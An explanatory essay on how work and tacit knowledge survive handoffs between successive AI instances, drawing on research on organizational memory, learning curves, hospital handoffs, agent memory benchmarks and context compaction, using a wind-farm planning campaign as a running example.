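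Some designs for shared memory record the reason for each rule. Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, propose splitting a company's policies and manuals into units that each contain a single rule. Each unit records when the rule applies, what to do, why the rule exists and which document it came from. In their example, an AI agent checks invoices for a company whose manual allows price differences below €250 for preferred suppliers. A separate policy sends any difference on medical equipment to a compliance review. An agent that has read only the manual would wrongly approve a €100 difference on a hospital scanner. If the company later lowers its limit to €100, it changes one unit and every agent gets the new figure.

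Only someone who knows why a rule exists can record the reason, and people often follow rules for years without learning it.

### A team with the code but not the understanding

The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the most important part of such an understanding could never be written down. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that programmers' main product is a theory they hold in their heads, rather than the program and its documentation. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

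Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions for a particular computer. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to adapt it to a different computer and a slightly larger programming language. Group B received the annotated code and extensive written discussion of the design, and could ask group A for advice.

Group B sent its plans for the new features to group A for review. In several major cases, group B did not use facilities already in the compiler and instead proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity and power. Group A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

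The documentation had discussed those facilities at length, but group B failed to see that this information applied to the problem it was working on. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

Naur's explanation was that, to fit a change into a program, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought nobody could reduce such resemblances to rules and, like Polanyi, he gave recognizing faces as an example. He concluded that newcomers had to work alongside people who already had the theory. He called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documentation alone, and advised a new team to throw away the old code and solve the problem afresh.

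He soon softened this claim, saying that rebuilding a theory takes a lot of effort at best and may produce one that differs from the original. This is more plausible, but his evidence is a few cases he had seen or heard about from people involved. Nobody gave the same documents to several teams to see how many could rebuild the theory.

The argument from similarity is also weaker for language models, because they learn such resemblances from examples, as they learn grammar. A successor could rebuild much of a theory by reading a project's code or a campaign's letters. It would have more trouble recovering the options its predecessor rejected. Naur pointed out that a programmer judges a design against alternatives that might have done the same job, and those exist only in the programmer's mind unless someone writes them down. His claim is now testable, because a coding agent can inherit a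 repository (a project's stored code) and nothing else.

What happened to the compiler could also happen to the wind farm. Suppose a committee member asks the company to move one turbine 60 metres. The predecessor had placed all six turbines so that a single track could serve them, but the site plan shows only the layout, not the reason for it. A successor might move the turbine and add a second track. That would satisfy the committee member, but five such changes would leave six tracks on the ridge and give the residents a much stronger case against the wind farm.

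### Fixes built into the assembly line

Naur's programmers had to keep changing their program, but a lot of other work is repetitive. In repetitive work, an organisation can keep what its people learned even if none of them remembers it.

Economists call improvement from practice "learning by doing." Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, gives the example of the Horndal steelworks in Sweden. For 15 years from the mid-1930s, its owners invested only in repairs and replacements, yet output per worker rose by about 2 percent a year. Economists usually credit the workers' growing experience, but the figures don't show whether the knowledge stayed in the workers' heads.

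In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) looked for such learning in a car plant's production records. According to Chicago Booth, the plant had just redesigned its cars, installed new machines, rearranged the assembly line and organised its workers into teams, so everybody was more or less starting over. Within eight weeks, average defects per car fell by more than 80 percent.

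Seven weeks after the first shift began building cars, the plant added a second. Its workers were probably less experienced, because senior staff could choose their shift and most preferred the first. Yet after watching the first shift for a week, they started with a much lower defect rate than the first shift had by then.

The plant had a procedure for making lessons permanent. Each team was responsible for five consecutive operations and wrote any problem on a whiteboard. Managers visited about every two weeks and decided with the team on fixes, such as moving the tools at a workstation or changing the order of the steps. Many of these fixes were in place by the time the second shift arrived. A new worker could avoid an old mistake without having heard of it, because the right tool was already within reach.

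Two other findings fit this explanation. Defects rose only slightly when experienced workers were absent, and the same workstations caused trouble on both shifts although different people worked at them, so the causes probably lay in the process. Levitt and colleagues concluded that the workers did not retain most of the knowledge themselves, even though the plant had acquired it through them.

Some of the second shift's success may have other causes. Its workers had spent a week watching, which is a form of handover, and new machines often need a few weeks of adjustment no matter who operates them. The knowledge was also narrow. When the plant introduced two more models built on the same platform, each began with a very high defect rate, even though the plant had been building a similar car for weeks.

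In a relay of AI instances, the harness can preserve conventions, like the assembly line. The wind-farm company could add a calendar tool that counts the 21 days from the date the clerk logged a letter. It could also block formal documents to the planning officer until someone has recorded a phone call to her. Every new instance would then follow both conventions without reading a note about either.

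The drawback is that a built-in rule stays in force after the reason for it is gone. If the officer goes on leave and her replacement dislikes phone calls, the instances will keep phoning until somebody changes the software, and whoever looks at it may be afraid to remove a rule that nobody can explain.

Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, used 48 months of records from many stores in an American retail chain. On average, higher staff turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was concentrated in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures, and higher turnover did no measurable harm where managers enforced them.

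Managers who enforce procedures may be better managers in other ways, for instance at training new staff, so the procedures may not explain all of the benefit. Ton and Huckman also limit their advice to work that consists of repeating known tasks, which includes filing documents with a council but not deciding what to offer the residents.

Procedures may also protect only against moderate turnover. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) followed 30 divisions of one agency. For tasks with strict rules, performance improved as turnover rose to a certain level and got worse beyond it. A relay that replaces its only worker every day has far more turnover than ordinary workplaces do.

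### Whether factories forget

Another line of research suggests that production knowledge fades even while the machines and manuals stay where they are. It starts from the learning curve, a formula for how costs fall with practice:

y = a × Q^b

Here y is the number of labour hours needed for the latest unit, a is the number needed for the first one, Q is the total number of units made so far, and b is a negative number that sets how fast the hours fall. The formula treats experience from years ago as equal to last week's. To allow for forgetting, researchers replace Q with a stock of experience, K, that can shrink:

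K this month = λ × K last month + units made this month

λ is the share of its experience that the organisation keeps from one month to the next, so a λ of 1 means it forgets nothing. If λ is 0.9, it loses a tenth of its experience every month, and only new production can make up for the loss.

In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied this idea to the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War, and estimated that the yards' knowledge faded quickly. Later studies of other businesses also found forgetting, at very different speeds. In 1995 Darr, Argote and Epple estimated that pizza franchises kept only 47 percent of their stock of knowledge over a month, which would leave about a tenth after three months. In a study published in 2000, Benkard estimated that an aircraft manufacturer kept 61 percent over a year.

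Argote and her colleagues found that hiring and firing made no significant difference in the shipyards, which counts against the obvious explanation that knowledge was lost because people left. The yards may also have forgotten less than earlier studies suggested. When a yard switches to a more difficult ship, it needs more hours, and in the cruder data this looks like lost knowledge. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) went back to the original documents in the National Archives and accounted for differences in what the yards were building. His estimates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones and may be zero.

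Strikes are another test, because the production workers all stop at once. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* reports that costs at the makers of the MD-80 and L-1011 aircraft rose slightly just before and after a strike, then soon returned to their usual level. Supervisors and managers had taken the workers' places on the assembly line during the strikes. An interruption may therefore do little lasting harm as long as some people who know the work stay on. In a relay, no instance stays on, so a director or an engineer would have to fill that role.

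*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, by David and Brachet, distinguishes experience lost when people leave from experience lost when people who stay get out of practice. Earlier research had combined the two. AI instances don't stay long enough to get out of practice, and their files don't degrade from disuse. But a file stays the same when the circumstances it describes change, whereas a worker who uses a procedure every day soon finds out when it no longer works.

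### Agents that keep their own files

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tests something close to a relay of instances learning the ways of an unfamiliar workplace. It introduces ReScopeBench, a set of 352 tasks in 18 simulated workplaces. Across these workplaces, the model books cinema tickets, arranges medical appointments, closes factory orders or files documents in the right folders.

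The model does 16, 24 or 32 tasks in a row in each workplace and starts every task with a fresh conversation. In one condition, it keeps what it wrote down earlier, which can include a memory file of up to 16,000 characters, a set of "skills" of up to 100,000 characters and a searchable history of past tasks. In the other condition, the harness deletes all this after each task. A budget limits how much the model can look up or do, so it can't rediscover everything each time.

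Huang and colleagues tested 20 models. They scored the work itself and used another model to check how much correct information the files contained. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models.

| Model | Task score without saved files | Task score with saved files | Structure recorded | Rules recorded | New facts recorded just after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 76.8 | 70.8 | 37.6 |
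| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 71.7 | 73.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 60.9 | 55.2 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 47.8 | 33.2 | 12.9 |

Saved files roughly tripled the scores of the strongest models. Gemini 4 Argon gained 55 points and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 53. Each model did the same tasks with and without the files, so the files almost certainly caused the gains. The gains were this large partly because Huang and colleagues set budgets too small for a model to search exhaustively. An agent with unlimited time to search would benefit less.

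"Structure" in the table means where things are and how they connect, and "rules" means the constraints on what to do with them. Seventeen of the 20 models recorded structure more completely than rules, and the average gap across all the models was 4.79 points. The gap shrank to 3.86 points when a different model did the checking. This difference is small, and Claude Opus 5.5 recorded rules more completely than structure. In the early tasks, the gap arose because the models had never recorded some of the rules correctly, not because they had recorded them and later lost them. ReScopeBench doesn't separately score whether a model recorded why a rule exists.

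A model might also record a fact and then fail to use it, as group B did with the compiler's documentation. Huang and colleagues checked this request by request in two of the workplaces. Models completed 95 percent of requests when their files already contained everything needed, and 71 percent when something was missing. In most of the failures where something was missing, the model never submitted anything.

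These models made much better use of their documents than group B did, but their task was easier. They had to apply a known rule to another example of a familiar kind of case, whereas group B had to extend a design in a direction its authors had not planned for.

### When the rules change without notice

ReScopeBench also includes 26 changes that the model isn't told about. For example, a folder moves while the rules for using it stay the same, a cinema cancels some showings and opens others, or an agency loses its authority to request emergency vehicles. The model can find out about these changes only by looking or by running into an error.

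No model's files contained more than 37.63 percent of the new facts just after the first task that a change affected. Performance also dropped on these tasks, with Gemini 4 Argon averaging 50, compared with 81 across all tasks.

Many of the models had not yet come across the new facts, so the low figure doesn't mean that they ignored most of what they saw. In the document-filing workplace, Huang and colleagues followed 122 cases in which a model's files had been right before the change. After the first affected task, 101 of these cases had no recorded lookup of the new value. Three tasks later, that number had fallen to four. By then, the files were right in 92 cases. In 12 others, the model had seen the new value but never recorded it correctly, and in 14 it had recorded the value and then lost it.

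A broader comparison covers 487 cases in eight workplaces. Over the first four affected tasks, the share of changed facts that were correct in the files rose from 21 to 65 percent, while the files kept around 90 percent of the facts that were still valid. Models seldom damaged accurate notes while correcting outdated ones, but they left many outdated notes uncorrected.

Some corrections were partial. The small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the new folder codes in its memory file but left the old ones in a skill file, so the next instance found both. GPT-5.5 handled a similar change better. It used a saved folder code, got an error and wrote a warning that the code was out of date. Two tasks later, it looked up the new code and replaced only that part of the entry. It then reused the entry successfully five times without checking again. Even before GPT-5.5 found the new code, the warning would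 have kept a successor from relying on the old one.

An agent could protect itself by checking every note before using it, but that can leave too little budget for the task itself. In one task, the models had to correct four medical forms with a budget of 17 units. Each correction took two units and each lookup took five, so a model could make only one lookup and still correct all four forms. All four models that Huang and colleagues compared already had the right information in their files. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 relied on it and corrected all four forms. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, from ByteDance, checked one record and also corrected all four. GPT-5.4 checked three records and had enough left for only one correction.

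GPT-5.4 had some reason to be cautious, because its files included a warning that one of the records had been inactive. If its notes had been out of date, the two models that trusted theirs would have looked careless. Recording the date and source of each entry would help a successor decide which entries to check. Kirchdorfer and colleagues propose recording the source.

In the planning campaign, checking tries other people's patience. The clerk will explain the 21-day rule once or twice, but not every morning. Not checking could be worse, because if a new clerk starts counting from the date on the letter instead, the company may find out only when it has missed a deadline.

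### Conventions an agent does not know it lacks

An agent that has never heard of a convention has no reason to look for it, whereas an outdated note would at least give the agent something to check.

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in software projects whose developers follow unwritten conventions. The researchers' agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 19 percent of a set of programming tasks from specialised projects. When they gave it the source code of every component that the correct solution relied on, its success rate rose to about 23 percent. They also let it explore the project and summarise what it had learned, but the summaries added very little.

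In one task, the agent had to set up a document search system. The project puts every search query into a standard template before converting it into numbers that the system can compare. The stored documents need the same template for the comparison to work well, but nothing in the project states this. The agent left the template out. It also failed to register its language model in a shared directory, so other parts of the system used a default model instead. The program ran without an error message and failed every test. The agent never suspected in its written reasoning that it was missing anything.

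The ecologist's wish to see an informal draft first could cause the same kind of failure. A new instance that sends only the official survey will get a polite acknowledgement, so it will have no reason to search 199 sessions of notes for the word "draft".

PRAXIS, Jiang and colleagues' system, uncovers such conventions through practice. It removes the body of an existing function (a self-contained piece of a program) and has the agent rewrite it from a description. It then runs both versions on the same inputs. If the results differ, the agent gets up to three rounds to correct its version, then writes down what it had misunderstood.

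PRAXIS attaches each lesson to the code it concerns and to connected code that it may affect. The lesson appears automatically whenever an agent later opens that code, so the agent doesn't need to know to ask for it. The success rate rose from 19 to 32 percent with PRAXIS, while the best competing system reached 27 percent. The benefit depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 improved from 16 to 43 percent, but Qwen3.6-Plus only from 26 to 27 percent.

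Agents seem able to recover much of this knowledge by reading the code, provided that the system organises the lessons and delivers them at the right moment. Jiang and colleagues conclude otherwise, but when they drew the lessons directly from the source code instead of from practice, the agent still solved 27 percent of the tasks, which preserves about two-thirds of the improvement. Automatic delivery was about as important as practice, since the agent solved 28 percent when it got its lessons through an ordinary search instead.

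This kind of practice needs a correct answer to compare against, and a campaign rarely has one. The wind-farm company could come close by giving an instance the early papers from an older planning application and comparing its drafts with what the successful applicant sent. The instance might learn about photographs from the lay-by this way, but not about the ecologist, because informal drafts don't end up in the public file.

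Automatic delivery is much easier to copy. The harness could display the line about informal drafts whenever an instance opens the ecologist's correspondence or starts work on a survey. Many software projects already use a simpler method. Developers list the project's conventions in a file called AGENTS.md, which coding agents can load before they start work. An agent can then learn a convention it didn't know to look for, as long as someone thought to include it.

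It therefore matters who writes the file and when. The disappointing summaries in Jiang and colleagues' early experiment suggest that an agent adds little by describing a project its successor could read for itself. A person who has worked on the project for years knows more, but may leave out whatever seems obvious. The best time to write an entry is probably just after a mistake. If the ecologist emails to complain, the instance learns what information it lacked and can add it to the file before its session ends.

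## What one handoff note can carry

In session 150 of the wind-farm campaign, an AI instance negotiates delivery hours for the lorries that must carry turbine parts through a village to reach the ridge. By evening, the planning officer has agreed by phone to a limit on those hours. The instance then writes a note for its successor, which starts with no information about the village.

The note should describe the state of the work. The company has offered to run lorries only between half past nine and three, but it still has to confirm this in writing. The note should also give the reason for those hours, which is a primary school on the route, because a successor that doesn't know about the school might trade an hour away for some other concession. The instance also tried to arrange a route through a quarry, but the owner refused on the phone. Unless the note mentions this, the successor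 may well suggest the quarry again. The highways engineer answered the proposal only with "noted", which may not mean yes, so the note should record that doubt. The next step is a confirmation letter by Thursday.

Instructions for AI-written notes cover some of this. The compaction prompt in *RECAP* (2026) lists progress, key decisions, constraints, remaining steps and critical data as things to include. It doesn't explicitly mention reasons, failed attempts or doubts, so a model could follow it exactly and still leave out the school, the quarry and the engineer.

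*Do Not Restart* (2026) deals with the state of the work, meaning which steps are finished and which remain. In its example, an agent has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. If the agent stops after paying, its successor must send the receipt without paying again. A successor that knows only the original request may pay twice.

The reasons for decisions get lost in a different way. In an agent's log, a result leads to a decision, which leads to an action. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that prose summaries merge these steps into a story, so a later reader can't trace a decision back to its evidence and reconsider it.

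### Why writers leave things out

The dismissed loan officers in Chile may have had a motive to withhold information, but well-meaning predecessors leave things out too. Nursing staff interviewed for *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units* said they forget things on hectic shifts and have no standard list of what to pass on. Some saw little need to repeat information because the whole team already knew the patients. One described a technician who took over without being told that a patient should not get heparin, a drug that prevents clotting.

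An AI instance has time to write, but it still has to judge what its reader doesn't know, and people are bad at this. Chang, Arora and colleagues asked junior doctors at the end of a night shift to predict what their successors would name as the important information about each patient (*Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, 2010). Arora reports that the most important item failed to get across 60 percent of the time, although both sides rated their communication very highly (*Problems with handoffs*, Today's Hospitalist). Boaz Keysar, another of the researchers, said that people find it very difficult to gauge how well others understand them (*Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital*, UChicago Medicine).

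The writer and reader may also disagree about what matters. In interviews for *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs*, nurses who receive patients after surgery said they often got details they found irrelevant, while the people handing over saw little value in the topics the nurses asked about.

Even a perfect judge of the reader would leave something out, because nobody knows in advance what will matter. *KVMem* (2026) puts this as a simple argument. Suppose two different histories, H₁ and H₂, produce the same summary:

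C(H₁) = C(H₂)

If two histories fit the same summary, a successor with only that summary can't answer a question that depends on which one happened. For example, the highways engineer might have written "noted" before or after he saw the traffic figures. If the note contains only his reply, the successor can't tell which, and the difference could decide whether the company needs to ask him again.

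### Structured handoffs in hospitals

Hospitals have tried to solve the problem by telling doctors what every handoff must contain. Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested a scheme called I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats back what she has understood.

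At each hospital, the researchers counted errors for six months, spent the next six introducing I-PASS, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year. The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23 percent. Injuries that better care could have prevented fell by 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Talking through a patient took 2.5 minutes on average, compared with 2.4 before.

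There was no control group, so other changes at the hospitals may have helped. But the hospitals started at different times, and the rate of unpreventable injuries barely changed, which makes it less likely that the cause was a general improvement in patients' health or a change in how thoroughly the nurses looked for harm. The doctors who classified the incidents also didn't know which period each came from.

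The size of the effect is less certain. Error rates fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, although handoffs improved at all of them. One hospital's rate fell by almost half, and without that hospital the overall drop is about 17 percent. Medication errors, the most common kind, hardly changed. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to none, which seems more than better handoffs could achieve.

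Besides the written note, I-PASS included a two-hour workshop for doctors, role plays, observation and feedback from senior staff, posters and a logo. The study can't separate the effect of the note from the rest. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* that I-PASS notes were still clearly better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications did not fall significantly. These outcomes were rarer than the errors Starmer and colleagues counted, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

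Two parts of I-PASS would improve the note about the lorries. With a contingency plan, the successor would know what to do if the engineer objects after all, perhaps offer to post someone at the school gate to direct traffic. In the synthesis step, the successor would restate where things stand while the predecessor's session is still open. If the successor wrote that the engineer had agreed, the predecessor could correct the mistake.

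### When the doctor does not come back

The end of an AI instance is more like the end of a medical rotation than a handover for the night. When a rotation ends, doctors in training move to a different post and their patients get a new doctor for good, whereas a doctor who hands over for the night often has the same patients again in the morning.

Denson, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients*, studied 230,701 discharges from ten American veterans' hospitals. They compared patients who were in hospital when a rotation ended, and who died or went home within the next seven days, with all other patients. Patients were more likely to die in hospital if the change of doctors involved an intern (a doctor in the first year of training), alone or with a more senior resident. Deaths in hospital did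 not differ significantly when only the resident changed, but deaths within 30 and 90 days were higher after every kind of change.

The comparison has a serious weakness because patients who stay longer are more likely to be in hospital on a changeover day and are usually sicker. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *End of rotation resident handoffs associated with slightly higher patient mortality*, the patients who changed doctors stayed nearly twice as long on average. Denson and colleagues adjusted for length of stay and other illnesses, but this may not remove the whole difference.

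They also made a fairer but smaller comparison, between patients admitted in the two days before a changeover and patients admitted on the same days two weeks later, and found no significant difference in deaths. *Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days*, a study of more than 95,000 patients over nine years, also found no link between a change of resident and death or transfer to critical care in the following week.

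It did find that patients stayed slightly longer, by 0.13 to 0.20 days. Doctors who take over may hesitate to send home someone they have just met, or may need time to get to know all their patients. If so, the main harm from a change of doctor is delay. But hospitals have other staff who know the patient and can catch mistakes, and an AI agent that takes over alone may have no such help.

### Ten minutes each

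Buck Shlegeris (2017) proposed a game to test what happens when a successor has hardly any time to get to know the work. One programmer gets a hard problem, works on it for ten minutes and sends an email to the next, who has seen nothing else. Shlegeris thought some programming would take less than twice as long this way, because each player could improve the previous player's code without much background. He doubted that any number of ten-minute turns could produce a good translation of a complicated sentence into idiomatic French. He expected ten-second turns to be hopeless and two-week turns to be much easier.

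Ought, a research organisation, ran the game in late 2018. Its *Progress update* (2018) describes the game as an exploratory project to see how people divide up problems when they can choose their own method. Players worked on mathematical puzzles that needed both an insight and a working program, and would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes alone. They shared a document for notes and an editor for code.

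Between them, 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four. Relay seems to have been much less efficient than working alone, but Ought didn't have anyone solve the same problems alone for comparison. The players were also new to the method, and 15 of the problems got five turns or fewer.

The notes seem to have mattered a lot. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had set out a small, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players began to cross out dead ends and mark which parts were worth reading. On one problem, a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end of a chain of 41 players, none of whom had time to find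 it.

METR's outside contractors seemed to need an hour or more to get oriented in unfamiliar code, so it's not surprising that Ought's players struggled with ten minutes. An AI instance can read ten pages in seconds and then work for hours. But it would face the same problem if its predecessor's note listed everything done so far without making clear what to do next.

### Taking over a half-finished repair

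In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much different kinds of notes help an AI agent continue another's work. Their title refers to the extra work a successor has to do because its predecessor explained too little. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, each of which should take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. An agent running on Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, began each task, and the researchers interrupted it at up to three points: after its first change to the code, after the first test result that followed, and after its first new change following a failed test.

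This gave 181 handoff points. At each one, KC and Budathoki froze the files and had a successor take over four times. Once, it got only the files and the original task. The other three times, it also got either the predecessor's full trace (the log of its commands, results and edits), a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields. The successors ran on one of three small open models, Qwen, Gemma or Devstral. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the median number of events, meaning the successor's actions and the results they returned.

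| What the successor received | Qwen: solved | Qwen: events | Gemma: solved | Gemma: events | Devstral: solved | Devstral: events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 42.5% | 49 | 34.3% | 175 |
| Full trace | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 21 | 49.2% | 73 |
| Free summary | 51.4% | 53 | 44.2% | 33 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 43.6% | 39 | 44.8% | 125 |

Information from the predecessor cut the median number of events by 20 to 59 percent and the amount of text the successor processed by 42 to 63 percent. Since everything else stayed the same, the information almost certainly caused these reductions. The figures leave out the work of writing the notes, but each note was a single short piece of text, while a successor without one repeated dozens of steps.

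The effect on solved tasks was smaller and less consistent. The full trace helped all three successors, by 6 to 15 percentage points. The two kinds of notes clearly helped only Devstral, by about 10 points. Their gains for Qwen and Gemma were small enough to be due to chance.

Much of Devstral's improvement came from preserving fixes its predecessor had already made. At 61 of the 181 points, the predecessor had fixed the problem but no one had confirmed it, so the successor only had to keep the fix intact. Devstral kept 77 percent of these fixes with files only and 98 percent with a free summary. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks it solved with a summary. Where the work was unfinished, the summary raised its success rate only from 13.6 to 16.4 percent. A note can evidently keep a successor from redoing or undoing finished work, but it helps less with a problem the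 predecessor couldn't solve.

### After a failed attempt

Successors that had only the files needed the most work when they took over after a failed test, with a median of 122 events for Qwen and 191 for Devstral. The files contain the result of the predecessor's last change but not why it made the change, what it tested or what failed. The successor may mistake a first reaction to an error for a finished idea. It has to rerun the tests and work out the failure itself, and it may first repeat an approach its predecessor had ruled out.

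The full trace was also most valuable here. It raised Devstral's success rate from 19 to 39 percent and Qwen's from 35 to 48 percent. But there were only 31 such points, so Devstral's gain amounts to six more tasks solved. Tasks on which the predecessor had failed a test are probably harder than average, which would explain part of the extra work. It would not explain the benefit of the trace, because KC and Budathoki compared successors on the same tasks.

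In the planning campaign, the quarry owner's refusal would be just as hard to recover from the files. They contain a map of the quarry route and a letter proposing it, but no record of the phone call. To a successor, the route looks like a promising idea that nobody has followed up.

### What a structured note looks like

In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, a program fills in some of the fields from the files and logs, and the predecessor's model fills in the rest. A note in this style for an invented fault, in which a calendar shows events at the wrong time, might look like this:

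| Field | Filled in by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Changed file | Program | The file that converts between time zones |
| Last test | Program | Clock-change test failed for an overnight event |
| Status | Program | Unfinished |
| Problem | Predecessor | Events appear an hour late in the week the clocks change |
| Failed attempt | Predecessor | Subtracting an hour fixed short events but broke overnight ones |
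| Doubt | Predecessor | Repeating events may rely on the old behaviour |
| What to undo | Predecessor | The subtraction, if the next step works |
| Next step | Predecessor | Convert the start and end times separately, then rerun the test |

The main advantage of having the program fill in fields is that the predecessor can't forget them or get them wrong. The wind-farm company's harness could also record letters sent, replies received and deadlines this way. It could not fill in a field for doubts, because only the predecessor knows that it wasn't sure what "noted" meant.

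### A form or free text

KC and Budathoki found little difference overall between structured notes and free summaries, though structured notes did better in some cases and worse in others. In one case, only the successor with the structured note solved the task, apparently because the note named the relevant test and what was uncertain about the partial fix. In another, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor failed while those with a summary or the full trace succeeded. Each result comes from a single attempt, so luck may have played a part.

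Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, found a clearer advantage for structure. In 739 artificial tasks, a model took over a conversation, an order-handling job or a progress report on unfinished coding work. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52.1 percent of tasks when it received a structured account of facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. It did so in 42.8 percent with a prose summary no longer than the structured account, and in 44.7 percent with only the last part of the original conversation.

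The comparison was somewhat biased towards structure, because the length limit cut off some of the summaries and the writer of the structured accounts of coding work could see the names of the required fields. On the 429 tasks with neither problem, the structured accounts still scored 3 points higher on a 100-point scale of requirements met. The two formats also contained different information, so the advantage may come more from what the writer was prompted to include than from the layout. That would fit the hospital results, where I-PASS got doctors to mention contingency plans they used to leave out.

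The result also depends on the scoring. All six models that Li and colleagues tested completed more tasks when given a structured account than when given the end of the conversation. But when the researchers also required the model to report the status of an order correctly, five of the six did worse with the structured account, though for most of those five the difference could be due to chance.

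GPT-5.4 succeeded in 57.9 percent of tasks when it had the complete history, and in 85.3 percent when the researchers told it the exact current state. The second figure is inflated, because the description of the state included much of what the model had to report. Still, the gap suggests that a successor can have every relevant message and fail to work out the current state from them. A good note could save it that work.

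A note doesn't guarantee that the successor will act on it. Li and colleagues examined 19 tasks in which the structured account clearly recorded that an address had already been changed. In two of 114 attempts, the successor changed it again. Such repeats are rare, but a second payment or threatening letter to the residents' lawyer could do lasting harm. In KC and Budathoki's study, some successors made the opposite mistake and trusted their predecessor's explanation when they should have checked it, even though they had been instructed to treat notes as evidence and not as established fact.

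### When the goal is not on file

All these AI experiments made the successor's job easier than it would be in a campaign. KC and Budathoki's tasks were short, and every successor received the original task description word for word, so no note had to explain the goal. The files did not change during the handoff, and the successor could check most of what it read by running tests. In a campaign, a planning officer may change her mind between two sessions, and the company can't detect that by running a test.

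Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents and listed 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81 percent of them. It lost only 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found much heavier losses in tests of mostly open models. According to Salle and colleagues, such side instructions survived only about 17 percent of the time in those tests.

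Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, which doesn't include prohibitions. A lost requirement is also easier to recover than a lost prohibition, because the half-built program gives a good idea of what it is supposed to do. Suppose the director of a wind-farm company said in March that nobody should write to councillors at their home addresses. A successor can infer from a half-finished noise statement that the council wants one, but nothing in the files would reveal the director's ban.

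These tests also mostly involve a single handoff. The instance in session 151 will soon write its own note, partly based on the one it received. If the note it received recorded the engineer's "noted" as agreement, its own note probably will too.

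## Summaries written from earlier summaries

The quarry owner's refusal in session 150 reaches the instance that runs session 200 only if all 50 handoff notes in between include it. If each instance sees only the latest note and its own session, most of these notes are summaries of summaries. The instance in session 170 can't check what the owner said on the phone, because it has only the details of the call that remain after 20 successive notes.

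Compaction usually works the same way within a session. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that deployed agents build each summary from the previous one because going back to the full history would take too many resources. Each round can discard more of the old material but can't restore any. Lost information can return only from the outside world, for instance if the quarry owner calls and refuses again.

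### Stories passed down a line

Psychologists have studied such sequences for almost a century. In a transmission chain, one person reads a story and retells it from memory to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. Frederic Bartlett used such chains to study the combined effect of many people's changes, and described his experiments in a 1932 book later reissued as *Remembering* (1995). As his English participants passed on one of the stories, a Native American legend called "The War of the Ghosts", it became shorter and more conventional.

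*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* attributes the rapid distortion in such chains to people's limited memory, limited attention and prior knowledge. It also mentions that some folktales have stayed fairly stable for centuries, possibly because their content is easy to remember.

Unlike Bartlett's participants, who relied on memory, an AI instance can copy a sentence word for word. It still has to decide which sentences to keep, and it often rewords them.

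### How the evidence fades

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out mathematically what happens when each learner learns only from the one before, a process called iterated learning. They were studying how languages change, but their model applies to any beliefs.

All learners start with the same prior, P(h), which is how likely they consider a hypothesis h before they see any evidence. Each then receives data d from its predecessor and updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

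P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

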